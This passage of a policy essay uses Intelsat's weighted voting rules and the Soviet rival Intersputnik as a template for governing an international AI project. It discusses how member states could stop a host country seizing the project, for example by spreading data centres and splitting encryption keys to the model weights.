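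Votes in Intelsat depended on investment. Comsat began with 61 percent of the votes, so the other members could decide nothing without it. But for important decisions, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat needed the support of partners with at least 12.5 percent of the votes.

The members had agreed to renegotiate, and new rules that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40 percent of the votes. A major decision now needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however many votes those three had. The second option meant that the United States could no longer block something nearly everyone else wanted.

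An AI project with rules like these could give the United States a reason to join while it was ahead and give its allies more influence later. It could also include the whole chip supply chain. Allies would have less reason to build their own systems, the way Britain built its own bomb after the United States excluded it.

Countries outside the project might still feel threatened. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. Two satellite networks could operate side by side without much danger. Unless China could join or share in the benefits, it would have more reason to fear an AI project that included the United States and most of its allies than one run by the United States alone.

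Voting rules would restrain the United States only if it continued to obey them. A country that hosted most of an AI project's data centres might be able to seize the most powerful technology in the world, whereas Intelsat's members could not have used a satellite to overthrow a government. Members could reduce this risk by placing data centres in several countries and dividing the encryption keys to the weights, so that no government could run the best model alone. They could also threaten to stop supplying chips and machines, which would be a strong threat while the project was growing but a much weaker one once the host had enough chips to build a successor model itself.
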